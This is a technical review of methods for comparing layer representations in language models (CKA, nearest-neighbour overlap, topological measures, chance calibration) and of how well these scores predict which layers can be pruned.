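Gahtan and colleagues summarise a whole CKA heatmap of the residual stream as one number. For a model with $L$ layers, effective depth is

$$D=\frac{L}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac kL\right)\rho(k)},$$

where $\rho(k)$ is the average CKA of all pairs of layers that are $k$ layers apart.

The formula for effective depth simplifies to 1 divided by the average value of the whole heatmap. There are $L-k$ pairs at distance $k$, so $(1-k/L)\,\rho(k)$ is the sum of their scores divided by $L$. Adding this up over all distances, doubling it for the mirrored half and adding 1 for the diagonal gives the sum of all cells divided by $L$, which is $L$ times the average.

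Llama-3.1-8B has an effective depth of 1.47, which corresponds to an average CKA of 0.68. Qwen3.5-0.8B has an effective depth of 1.08 and an average CKA of 0.93. Gemma-3-12b, with an average CKA of 0.44, is the only model whose effective depth exceeds the reference value for unrelated updates, which corresponds to an average CKA just above 0.5.

You can't tell from a heatmap's average score whether it has blocks. A heatmap with two blocks of equal size, with scores of 1 inside them and 0 everywhere else, has an average of 0.5 and an effective depth of 2. The smooth heatmap of unrelated updates has almost the same effective depth but no blocks.

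A high average is also weak evidence of anything a model has learned. Gahtan and colleagues computed effective depth for the same architectures with random weights. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B had an average CKA of about 0.90, so training made its layers less alike. Training made the layers of Qwen3.5-4B more alike, raising the average from about 0.67 to 0.89. In Pythia-1.4B, the average fell during training from about 0.93 after 2 billion tokens to 0.70 after 300 billion.

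### How one long token makes a block

In many language models, one or a few tokens have vectors far longer than the rest. The extra length usually comes from a few coordinates with extremely large values, known as massive activations. Gahtan and colleagues measured this effect for the first token of the text. At its peak, in layer 2, that token's vector was 310 times as long as the others' in Llama-3.1-8B and 203 times as long in Mistral-7B. The factor was 11 in Gemma-3-12b and at most 2.7 in the three OLMo-2 models.

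The usual explanation involves attention sinks. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. Models often learn to put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token can attend only to itself, so if every text opens with the same marker, as in Llama, the first token's vector at a given layer is identical in every text.

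A small example shows how such a token affects linear CKA. Suppose a text has 100 tokens. At layer A, 99 of them have mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. At layer B, the same 99 tokens have collapsed into three groups of 33. Vectors are identical within each group and perpendicular between groups. The remaining token's vector is perpendicular to all the others and has the same length at both layers.

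| Length of the remaining token | Linear CKA between layers A and B |
|---|---|
| Token left out | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.99999 |

When the long token has a length of 100, any other rearrangement of the 99 tokens would also leave CKA close to 1, provided they keep their length and stay at right angles to the long token. After centering, the long token's contribution to each Gram matrix has a Frobenius norm of 9,900, while the other tokens' contribution has a norm of at most 99. Each Gram matrix is therefore within 0.6 degrees of the long token's contribution, so the two matrices are at most 1.2 degrees apart and CKA is at least 0.9998.

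The same token also creates a sharp edge in the heatmap. Suppose that at the layer before A, the first token still has length 1 and the other 99 tokens have the same vectors as at layer A. CKA between these two layers is only 0.10. If the long token appears at layer 2 and shrinks again near the top of the model, the heatmap will have a bright block with dark borders, even if the other tokens change gradually throughout.

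Adding more tokens dilutes the effect slowly. If the other $n$ tokens have length 1 and a participation ratio of $\gamma$, the long token starts to dominate once its squared length exceeds about $n/\sqrt\gamma$. For 1,024 tokens and a participation ratio of 10, the threshold is a length of about 18. Stacking many texts in one table does not help, because each text adds its own long first token.

Position-wise cosine similarity mostly avoids this problem because it weights every token equally. If the 99 short tokens all turned by a right angle between layers A and B, the average cosine would be 0.01. An RBF kernel also reduces the problem, because moving a token further away barely changes the kernel if the token is already far from all the others. A single long token is therefore less likely to cause the blocks in *CAST* than it would be with linear CKA.

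When the tokens of each text are averaged, the effect of a large first-token vector depends on whether the texts have the same number of tokens. If they do, and the vector is the same in every text, it adds the same amount to every average, and centering removes it. If the texts differ in length, it adds more to the averages of shorter texts. The averages then spread out along one direction according to text length, and a block in the heatmap may reflect little more than those differences in length.

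### A few data points can make or break a block

The main evidence that a few inputs can cause blocks comes from image networks. In a 2020 study of wide and deep networks, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found long runs of similar layers in high-capacity networks. The layers in a block shared a dominant first principal component, but this component differed greatly between networks trained from different random starts.

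Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images with similar simple statistics. These images dominated the geometry of every layer in the block, and they could differ between training runs. The block formed early in training, while the dominant images continued to change substantially. These blocks reflect something about the data, but they are poor evidence of a processing stage that all networks of the same design share.

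Davari and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, made a broader criticism, also based mainly on image networks. They showed that moving a few points can change CKA drastically, and that a network's heatmap can be altered with little change in what the network does.

A simple calculation reproduces the first effect. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly through a 50-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. If 20 of them move 10 units in the same direction, about three and a half times the typical distance between two points, and the other 980 stay still, CKA between the old and new sets is only about 0.28. In a simple network whose next layer gives that direction no weight, the output would not change. A transformer's output could still change, because the model normalises each vector before the next block uses it, which would shrink the longer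 vectors' components in every other direction.

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) uses a test modelled on Davari and colleagues' work. The test moves 2% of the points, both in a synthetic set like the one above and among 10,000 image representations from a vision transformer, and treats a score close to 1 as correct. That standard is reasonable for checking whether most points kept their arrangement, but a low score may be more informative if a later layer depends on the 2% that moved.

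### Checking whether a block is an artefact

Gahtan and colleagues ran the most relevant checks for language models. They repeated their measurements with only the second token, with every token vector rescaled to the same length before averaging, and with the largest principal components removed from each layer. The table shows the average CKA of the heatmap for six models, converted from their results.

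| Model | Longest first token, relative to the others | Standard method | Second token only | Tokens rescaled | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310× | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 203× | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 25× | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 11× | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
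| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4× | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5× | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Rescaling the tokens raised the average similarity considerably in the four models with the longest first tokens and made no difference in OLMo-2-7B, which has no such token. Long tokens therefore seem to make these heatmaps darker overall, so they are probably not why the layers looked so similar. This fits the example above, where the long token produced a CKA of only 0.10 between the layers before and after it appeared.

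The averages also limit what blocks can remain. If a heatmap has an average of $m$, the average CKA between the lower and upper halves of the model must be at least $2m-1$, because no score within the halves can exceed 1. For Llama-3.1-8B without its top component, this lower bound is 0.68, which rules out a sharp division into two unrelated halves. A small separate block, such as the first two layers, could still be there because it would barely affect the average. Finding out would require comparing the heatmaps before and after each check, but Gahtan and colleagues' results concern only the average.

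The most direct way to deal with the first token is to leave out only that token. Gahtan and colleagues instead kept only the second token, which can draw only on itself and the first. The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3.5-9B may therefore come from using a token with almost no context. Checking the lengths of all the token vectors beforehand also helps, since an outlier can occur elsewhere in the text.

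Rescaling every token's vector to the same length deals with outliers wherever they occur. In the example with 100 tokens, it would lower CKA from 0.99999 to 0.14. It also discards real differences in length, but these matter little if the aim is to compare what later blocks receive after normalisation.

Removing the top principal component is the hardest check to interpret. The component may come from one token with a large norm, but it may also separate two classes or topics. If a block disappears after the removal, this shows that the block depended on that direction, but not whether the direction was meaningful. To find out, researchers need to look at which tokens or texts have the highest and lowest values along it. Scoring each data point separately, as in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), can also help identify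 the points on which two layers disagree.

Changing the rows tests whether a pattern comes from the model or from the chosen inputs. Lee and colleagues did this after using CKA on 87 mathematics problems to identify a span of layers in each of their six pairs of models. They repeated the analysis with problems from the AIME, a harder competition. The new span overlapped the original in only two of the six pairs with the 2024 problems, and in none with the 2025 problems. The models were the same each time, so the location of the span depended strongly on the text.

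Gahtan and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of their passages for five models, and the results hardly varied. This stability rules out noise from the choice of passages within one collection. But resampling is no substitute for changing the texts, because every resampled text still has a first token with a long vector, which could be producing the results.

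## Nearest neighbours, kernel width and topology

A single very long token can push linear CKA almost to 1, whatever the other tokens do. Nearest-neighbour overlap avoids this by ignoring how far apart tokens are and using only which ones are closest. For each token, it takes the $k$ closest other tokens at each of two layers and counts how many appear on both lists:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{A}(i)\cap N_k^{B}(i)|}{k}.$$

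Here $N_k^A(i)$ is the list of the $k$ tokens nearest to token $i$ at layer A. If seven of a token's ten nearest tokens are the same at both layers, that token contributes 0.7, and the score is the average over all tokens. A token that moves very far away gets a new list and drops out of the other tokens' lists. In a text of 100 tokens, one such token typically lowers the score by no more than about 0.02.

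Nearest-neighbour lists depend on the distance measure. Among the vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of the first is (1, 1) by Euclidean distance but (10, 0) by angle.

### What neighbour lists miss

Nearest-neighbour overlap can stay high even when the large-scale arrangement changes completely. Suppose eight tokens lie on a line in four close pairs, with the pairs centred at 0, 10, 20 and 30 and the two tokens of each pair 1 apart. At the next layer, the pairs have moved to 10, 30, 0 and 20. Every token keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at $k=1$ is 1, but linear CKA is 0.000004. In the earlier example of six tokens in two groups, CKA was 0.9998 although no token kept its nearest neighbour.

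For the six tokens, the overlap also depends heavily on $k$. It is 0 at $k=1$ but 1 at $k=2$, because each token's two nearest neighbours are always the other two members of its group.

Even unrelated layers share some neighbours by chance. Each token on the first layer's list of $k$ neighbours has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of also being on the second layer's list, so this is also the expected overlap. With ten neighbours, it is about 10% for a text of 100 tokens and 0.5% for 2,048 items.

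A fixed $k$ also becomes a smaller share of the set as the number of items, $n$, grows. Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images, always using the ten nearest neighbours. As the sets grew, the median overlap fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Chance overlap fell even faster, so the median rose from about 2 to 14 times chance. When 10 and 100 neighbours were the same share of their sets, the medians differed by at most 4%. Comparisons between texts of different lengths should therefore keep $k/n$ constant rather than $k$.

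### Neighbours at different depths

In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) applied nearest-neighbour overlap to 24 language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They represented each of 2,048 web texts by its last token and found its ten nearest neighbours by angle. They then compared every layer of one model with every layer of another.

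The resulting heatmaps had a bright diagonal because layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to have similar neighbours, while layers at different depths did not. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B (out of 32) and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B (out of 42) shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 shared six. Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none.

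Although these heatmaps compare different models, their diagonal implies that neighbours also change from layer to layer within each model. If two layers of Llama had identical neighbours, they would have the same overlap with every layer of Gemma. The change is uneven, since the late layers in the comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B were all relatively similar.

To test the diagonal, Wolfram and Schein cut each heatmap into blocks of 5 by 5 cells and reassembled randomly chosen blocks 100,000 times. This kept the similarity between adjacent layers but destroyed any pattern across the whole heatmap. The diagonal was brighter than expected in every pair of models, and the largest p-value was 0.005. The diagonal also remained visible when they used only the nearest neighbour.

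It is less clear what the shared neighbours have in common. Many of the ice-climbing text's neighbours at the earlier depth ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The researchers found no such common feature at the later depth.

The diagonal disappeared when the researchers replaced the texts with random strings of 100 characters. Early and late layers then resembled one another across models, mostly because they grouped strings with the same last few characters. The researchers calculated that the probability of an overlap of 0.4 between unrelated layers would be about $10^{-143{,}449}$. An overlap far above chance can therefore still come from something as superficial as a shared ending.

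The choice of text also mattered for ordinary language. The original Gemma-2-9B and its instruction-tuned version had similar nearest neighbours at every depth on web text, but their later layers were much less alike on prompts designed to test instruction-following.

Each row was the last token of a different text, so these results don't show whether tokens within one text change neighbours at the same depths.

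### Choosing the kernel width

CKA with the RBF kernel, $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, still uses the distance $d$ between token representations, but the kernel width $\sigma$ limits the influence of distant pairs. With $\sigma = 1$, pairs at distances of 1, 3 and 20 have similarities of 0.61, 0.01 and practically 0.

With a very wide kernel, every similarity is close to $1-d^2/2\sigma^2$. Centering removes the constant 1 and leaves the squared distances, so the score approaches linear CKA. Narrowing the kernel makes close pairs count more, but only up to a point, as the six-token example shows.

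| Kernel width σ | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

At $\sigma=10$, the two distant groups still dominate the score, while at $\sigma=1$ it responds to the changes within each group. At $\sigma=0.5$, standard CKA rises again because each token has almost no similarity to any other token. Both Gram matrices then have ones on the diagonal and values near 0 elsewhere, so they match however the tokens are arranged. The debiased version avoids this false match by leaving out the diagonal. With a narrow kernel, CKA therefore needs debiasing or a comparison with shuffled data.

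The same $\sigma$ can be narrow at one layer and wide at another. If the distances between tokens are four times larger in late layers than in early ones, a width that covers many neighbours in an early layer may cover hardly any in a late one. Setting $\sigma$ to a fraction of each layer's median distance, as Kornblith and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compares 64 vision models on 23 image datasets using both a global measure, linear CKA, and a more local one, CKA with an RBF kernel of width 0.2. The researchers averaged the similarity of each pair of models over the datasets and found that the two measures' averages were highly correlated. They saw similar trends with both kernels, so they used linear CKA for most of their analysis.

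Their result suggests that vision models that arrange images similarly overall also tend to match in the details. It doesn't make the narrow kernel redundant for comparing layers, because a high correlation over many pairs of models can include exceptions, and averaging over data sets can hide them. Layers of one transformer may also share a dominant direction or an outlier token throughout the stack. Linear CKA would then be high for nearly every pair, and only a narrower kernel could distinguish the layers.

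### Pieces and loops

Nearest-neighbour overlap and RBF kernels both require choosing a scale. Persistent homology, a method from topology, examines all scales in turn.

The method starts with the tokens of one layer as separate points and a distance threshold of 0. As the threshold grows, the method links every pair of tokens whose distance is below the threshold. Separate groups of tokens merge until only one group remains. Links can also form a ring around an empty space, called a one-dimensional hole, or loop. Whenever three tokens are all linked, the method fills in the triangle between them, and a loop disappears once triangles cover the space inside it.

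For example, four tokens might form a square with sides of length 1. At a threshold of 1, the four sides appear, joining the tokens into one piece and creating a loop. At 1.41, the diagonals appear and triangles fill the square. The loop lasts from 1 to 1.41, so its persistence is 0.41. Researchers often treat long-lasting features as real structure and short-lived ones as noise, though short-lived ones can be real too.

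Merging the pieces follows the same steps as building a minimum spanning tree, so the merge thresholds equal the lengths of the tree's links. Loops add information that the tree doesn't contain.

A list of these thresholds doesn't record which tokens merged. In the six-token example, pieces merge at thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 20 in both layers, so the lists are identical even though every token has a new nearest neighbour. A useful comparison of two layers' topology has to track which tokens merge.

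### Following topology across layers

Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), a measure by Barannikov and colleagues, relies on both layers containing the same tokens. As Klabunde and colleagues explain in their survey, RTD first divides each layer's distances by their 90th percentile to make the scales comparable. At every threshold, it then compares the links at one layer with the combined links of both layers. If two pieces are separate at the first layer but joined in the combined set, the layers differ. RTD adds up how long these differences last as the threshold grows.

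If only connected pieces count, the sum equals the length of the first layer's spanning tree minus the length of a spanning tree that uses the shorter of the two distances for every pair. In the six-token example, these lengths are 26 and 24. Dividing the difference by the 90th percentile, about 20.2, gives 0.10. RTD therefore detects the swap that the separate lists of thresholds missed.

An RTD of 0 means that the representations are equivalent, but it is hard to say how large 0.10 is, because RTD has no upper limit and more tokens allow more disagreements to add up. The usual procedure keeps the sample size constant by averaging over ten random subsets of 500 items. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) addresses the problem of scale with a normalised topological score. It also proposes a symmetric version of RTD, because the original depends on which layer comes first.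 A faster variant, RTD-lite, appeared in 2025.

Most of the evidence for RTD comes from image networks. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment that compared each layer of two convolutional networks during training with the same layer after training. RTD fell as training progressed, as a measure of difference should. It also correlated with how often two trained models made different predictions, although the survey calls for more experiments on that link.

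Zigzag persistence suits a stack of layers better than ordinary persistence does. Ordinary persistence follows pieces and loops as the threshold grows within one layer, while zigzag persistence follows them from one layer to the next. It connects neighbouring layers through an intermediate step, for example one that contains only the links present at both. A loop at layer 12 that survives this step and is still there at layer 13 counts as the same loop, and its lifetime is measured in layers instead of distances.

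*Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this method to several language models. In Llama 3 8B, given texts from the SST data set of movie reviews, most loops lasted only a few layers. These short-lived loops became less common with depth, and long-lived ones were concentrated in the middle layers, but both kinds increased sharply in the last two layers. The other models showed the same broad pattern.

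Long-lived loops suggest that the middle layers preserve some relations among several items at once. A layer heatmap can't show this, because each cell compares only two layers. Two adjacent pairs of layers could both have high scores while preserving different loops.

Loops are much harder to interpret than neighbours. A loop doesn't correspond to any known linguistic property, and even random points produce many short-lived ones. To interpret loop counts, researchers would need to know which texts form each loop and how many loops to expect from random data with similar distances.

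### Calibration against chance

Different scores have different chance levels, so a CKA of 0.5 may be weaker evidence of similarity than a neighbour overlap of 0.1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a correction that works for any score with a known maximum. The researchers shuffle the rows of one representation matrix, so that each item is paired with a random other item, and recompute the score. They repeat this at least 200 times and find the value $\tau$ that about 95% of the scores don't exceed. The calibrated score is

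$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. A perfect match stays at 1.

The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap does not depend on the width of the model. For linear CKA, Shi and colleagues give the average shuffled score as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_A\gamma_B}}{n-1},$$

where $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ are the participation ratios of the two layers. With 1,024 tokens and a participation ratio of 10 at both layers, this is only 0.01, far below the 0.80 for random data 4,096 numbers wide.

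Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. This introduces another bias, because deeper models have more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high score by luck. To correct for this, the researchers apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, record the highest score after each shuffle, and use these maxima to set the threshold.

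They used this correction to test the claim that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable, with data from 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's capability.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
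| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The researchers conclude that capable models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on a common overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Overall similarity remained after calibration, and all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of score. But the tendency for CKA to rise with capability weakened.

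They also argue that the distances between neighbours differ across models. With an RBF kernel of width 0.1, raw CKA was near 1 but calibrated CKA was about 0. That kernel may have been too narrow to measure anything. If all vectors have length 1, as they do in Shi and colleagues' work on the same images and captions, even two items with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a kernel similarity of only 0.00005.

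Shi and colleagues dispute the main conclusion as well. The threshold for a maximum over layers depends on the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest score. If that chance level grows faster than the score as models get larger, calibration can remove or reverse a real trend. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

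The two papers also disagree on debiased CKA, which should need little further correction because its average chance level is already zero. Calibration removed its trend in the table above, but changed it by 0.06 or less in Shi and colleagues' four model families. They measured the trend against model size within each family rather than capability across families, and two of the families had only three sizes. So far, the growth in neighbour overlap has held up under calibration, but whether overall similarity also grows is unresolved.

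### Calibrating layers of one model

This evidence is about agreement between different models, mostly across images and text. It doesn't imply that inputs keep the same nearest neighbours from layer to layer within one language model, and Wolfram and Schein's results suggest that they often don't.

The shuffling procedure itself carries over because it measures the chance level of CKA separately for each pair of layers. Searching for the best match is also still a problem, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of different layers, and the highest score will be high partly because it was picked from so many.

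The calibration guarantee assumes that when two representations are unrelated, every pairing of their rows is equally likely. Tokens drawn from several texts violate this assumption because tokens from the same text tend to resemble one another. For grouped data, the researchers recommend shuffling only in ways that preserve the groups. Shuffling tokens only within each text would keep the differences between texts in the baseline, so the calibrated score would reflect how the layers arrange tokens inside a text.

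Calibration does not correct for the long token. In the earlier example of 100 tokens, one with a length of 100, linear CKA was 0.99999. A shuffle pairs the long token with a short one 99% of the time, and CKA then drops to about 0.0001. The threshold is therefore close to 0, and the calibrated score remains 0.99999.

Chance is also a very weak baseline for two layers that share a residual stream, because almost any such pair will score higher than a random pairing of tokens. Gahtan and colleagues used two stricter baselines for effective depth: untrained models and unrelated updates.

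## Does a high similarity score mean a layer can be removed?

Even a similarity score far above every baseline only describes two sets of vectors. It doesn't show what the model could still do after layer pruning, which deletes whole layers to make a model smaller and faster. The usual argument for pruning makes three inferences, each of which can fail: that a layer whose output resembles its input does little, that the model can therefore run without it, and that several such layers can be removed together.

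### Block Influence and angular distance

Men, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned the argument into a ranking in *ShortGPT*. Their Block Influence is one minus the position-wise cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\!\left(h_i^{(\ell-1)},\,h_i^{(\ell)}\right).$$

A layer whose input and output have a cosine similarity of 0.95 has a Block Influence of 0.05. ShortGPT removed the layers with the lowest Block Influence first and concluded that language models contain more redundant layers than expected.

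Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for a run of $n$ consecutive layers to remove. They measured the angle between the last token's vector before and after the whole run, as a share of 180 degrees:

$$d(\ell,n)=\frac1\pi\arccos\!\left(\frac{h^{(\ell)}\cdot h^{(\ell+n)}}{\|h^{(\ell)}\|\,\|h^{(\ell+n)}\|}\right).$$

This angular distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at a right angle. A cosine similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of 0.10. Measuring across the whole run of layers matters because small turns can add up or cancel. Four layers that each turn a vector by 18.2 degrees could turn it by 73 degrees together, or bring it back to where it started. Each layer has a Block Influence of 0.05 in both cases.

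In Llama 2 70B, the first removals barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Accuracy fell immediately on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Gromov and colleagues suggested that reasoning depends on the deeper layers more than factual recall does.

A high similarity score doesn't reliably show that a layer does little. As the formula for one update showed, a sizeable output can leave the cosine close to 1, especially in later layers, where the residual stream vector is longer. And even a layer that changes the stream very little can be indispensable.

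### A small change that decides the answer

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte et al., 2026) proves that removing the layer with the lowest Block Influence in a model can reduce accuracy from 100% to 0%, even when that layer's Block Influence is arbitrarily close to zero.

The simplest version of their construction has a stream three numbers wide. A classifier reads the first two numbers and picks the class with the larger one. The correct answer is the first class. Every token starts as (0, 1, 0), and three blocks follow:

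- Block 1 adds 10 to the third number.
- Block 2 adds 1 to the first number.
- Block 3 adds ten times the first number to itself and subtracts 10 from the third.

| Block | Vector after the block | Cosine across the block | What the classifier reads if the block is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 10) | 0.10 | 11 and 1, correct |
| 2 | (1, 1, 10) | 0.995 | 0 and 1, wrong |
| 3 | (11, 1, 0) | 0.11 | 1 and 1, a tie |

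Block Influence would remove block 2 first, which is the only removal that makes the answer wrong. It would keep block 1 longest, although the model doesn't need it. (The last column ignores normalisation. The proof handles normalisation in the full model by choosing its parameters to cancel the effect.)

The example works because block 3 amplifies the small change that block 2 makes, and block 1 makes a large change in a coordinate that the classifier does not use. Replacing the 10s with larger numbers brings the cosine similarity across block 2 as close to 1 as desired.

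Centering removes the large coordinate, because it is the same for every token. In the general version of the proof, which allows any number of classes, each text is a single token whose starting vector already records the correct class, but in coordinates that the classifier does not read. Block 2 copies the class into the coordinates that the classifier does read. The centered cosine across block 2 is only 0.71, so the block no longer looks redundant. However, centering would not remove a large irrelevant part that differed between tokens.

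Linear CKA is misleading even in the general version. Copying the class into new coordinates doubles every entry of the centered Gram matrix, and CKA ignores uniform scaling, so the score across block 2 is exactly 1. The arrangement of the texts has not changed, but the class information is now in coordinates the classifier can use.

Mutual information, which measures how much one representation reveals about another, would not detect the change either. Kornblith and colleagues note that it is invariant to any invertible transformation, so in a fully invertible network it is the same between every pair of layers. Later layers, however, can only use information in a form that their weights can process.

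The theorem doesn't show how common such layers are, because its proof uses a model built by hand, with the answers stored in its embeddings.

### How well cosine predicts the damage

Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured accuracy on ten data sets. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important, and compared the accuracy after removing each of the remaining 28 with that layer's cosine-based score.

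Layers that changed the stream more tended to cause more damage when removed, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. Squaring these values shows that the score accounted for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy change.

OLMo's layer 16 is similar to the constructed example. It had one of the low scores that mark a layer as removable, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average and reduced accuracy to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

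The paper also reports that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8% of cases. This sounds worse than it is, because a random ordering of 28 layers would miss the exact rank 96.4% of the time, and even a good score would often be off by one or two places. The researchers counted 53.6% of cases as substantial errors. This figure is more informative, though it depends on how large an error they counted as substantial.

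One problem is that the effect of removing a layer depends on the task. Removing OLMo's block 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. In Mistral, removing block 23 raised accuracy by about 25% on MathInstruct and lowered it by about 6% on CodeAlpaca. Cosine scores cannot predict these differences because they hardly varied between data sets. That stability had led He and colleagues to conclude in 2024 that a layer's importance is largely independent of the task.

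At least some of the immediate loss on reasoning tasks described earlier came from removing the wrong layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers by measured accuracy instead of cosine similarity, Llama 3 8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers, and its GSM8K accuracy barely fell after the first two removals. The comparison isn't exact, because Gromov and colleagues removed consecutive layers together, while Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured again after each step. When they compared both strategies, some of the differences shrank.

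### Cosine against other ways of choosing

A weak predictor can still be useful if the alternatives are worse. Hinostroza and colleagues used several scores to choose which 25% of Llama 3 8B to remove, then tested the pruned models on eight benchmarks without further training. They chose the layers either separately for each benchmark, using its training questions, or once, using a mixture of 10% of the training questions from all eight.

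| Basis for choosing what to remove | Average accuracy, chosen per benchmark | Average accuracy, chosen once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Accuracy after removal | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Cosine between input and output | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Change in the model's output probabilities | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Estimated change in loss from gradients | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Perplexity after removal | 54.9 | 47.1 |

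Choosing layers by measured accuracy worked best in both settings. Cosine similarity came second, ahead of methods that use the model's output in other ways. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, did especially badly when the researchers had to choose one set of layers for all tasks.

Cosine was also steadier, with an average near 60 whichever data set the researchers used to choose the layers. Accuracy-based selection still reached 63.2 with questions from ARC-Easy alone, but only 50.2 with C4, a collection of web text. In this experiment, cosine was therefore the better method for producing a general-purpose model when only web text was available for choosing the layers.

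Many pruning studies then train the shortened model briefly to repair the damage, a step called healing. Healing can hide a poor choice of layers. When 25% of the layers were removed, even random removal was competitive after healing. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, selecting layers by accuracy scored 60.5 and selecting them by cosine similarity scored 59.6. The choice mattered more at 50% removal, where accuracy scored 42.2, cosine 31.2 and random removal 20.5. At 75%, cosine did no better than random removal (9.3 against 9.4). The researchers used the test set to pick the best of up to ten rounds of training, which inflates all these scores somewhat.

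A healed model that performs well after light pruning is therefore poor evidence that cosine found layers the original model did not need.

### The StructLens pruning test

Sakajo and colleagues tested whether comparing the arrangement of tokens would identify removable layers better than cosine. They kept the Block Influence formula but replaced cosine with CKA or with scores based on spanning trees. One of these scores, Edge-Edit, counts the links that differ between two layers' trees. Links can only run from earlier to later tokens, so no loops can form and each token links to the closest token before it. Edge-Edit is therefore the number of tokens whose closest earlier token changes between the two layers.

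They removed about 10% of the layers, which meant four of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Layers 24, 25 and 26 were among the four for cosine, CKA and Edge-Edit alike, so the comparison between these methods depends only on the fourth layer.

| Score used | Fourth layer removed | ARC-Easy | MMLU | CMMLU | GSM8K | Multinews | VCSUM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpruned) | – | 85.8 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 70.4 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 53.8 |
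| Edge-Edit | 23 | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.1 | 57.1 | 25.1 | 16.2 | 50.1 |
| Cosine | 27 | 78.3 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 | 23.1 | 8.7 | 45.7 |
| CKA | 31 | 75.3 | 66.9 | 54.2 | 5.8 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 37.0 |

CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. Multinews and VCSUM are summarisation tasks, scored by overlap with a reference summary.

Edge-Edit beat cosine by 4.4 points on average. About 80% of this gap comes from GSM8K and VCSUM, and all of it comes from removing layer 23 instead of layer 27. This is one choice between two layers in one model, so it can't show that trees are generally the better guide. Tree-Edit, another score computed from the same trees, selected layers 23, 24, 26 and 27 for removal. It averaged 45.8, about the same as cosine, and scored lower on GSM8K, at 40.9. A third score, Cos-Struct, selected the same four layers as Edge-Edit, so its identical results aren't separate confirmation.

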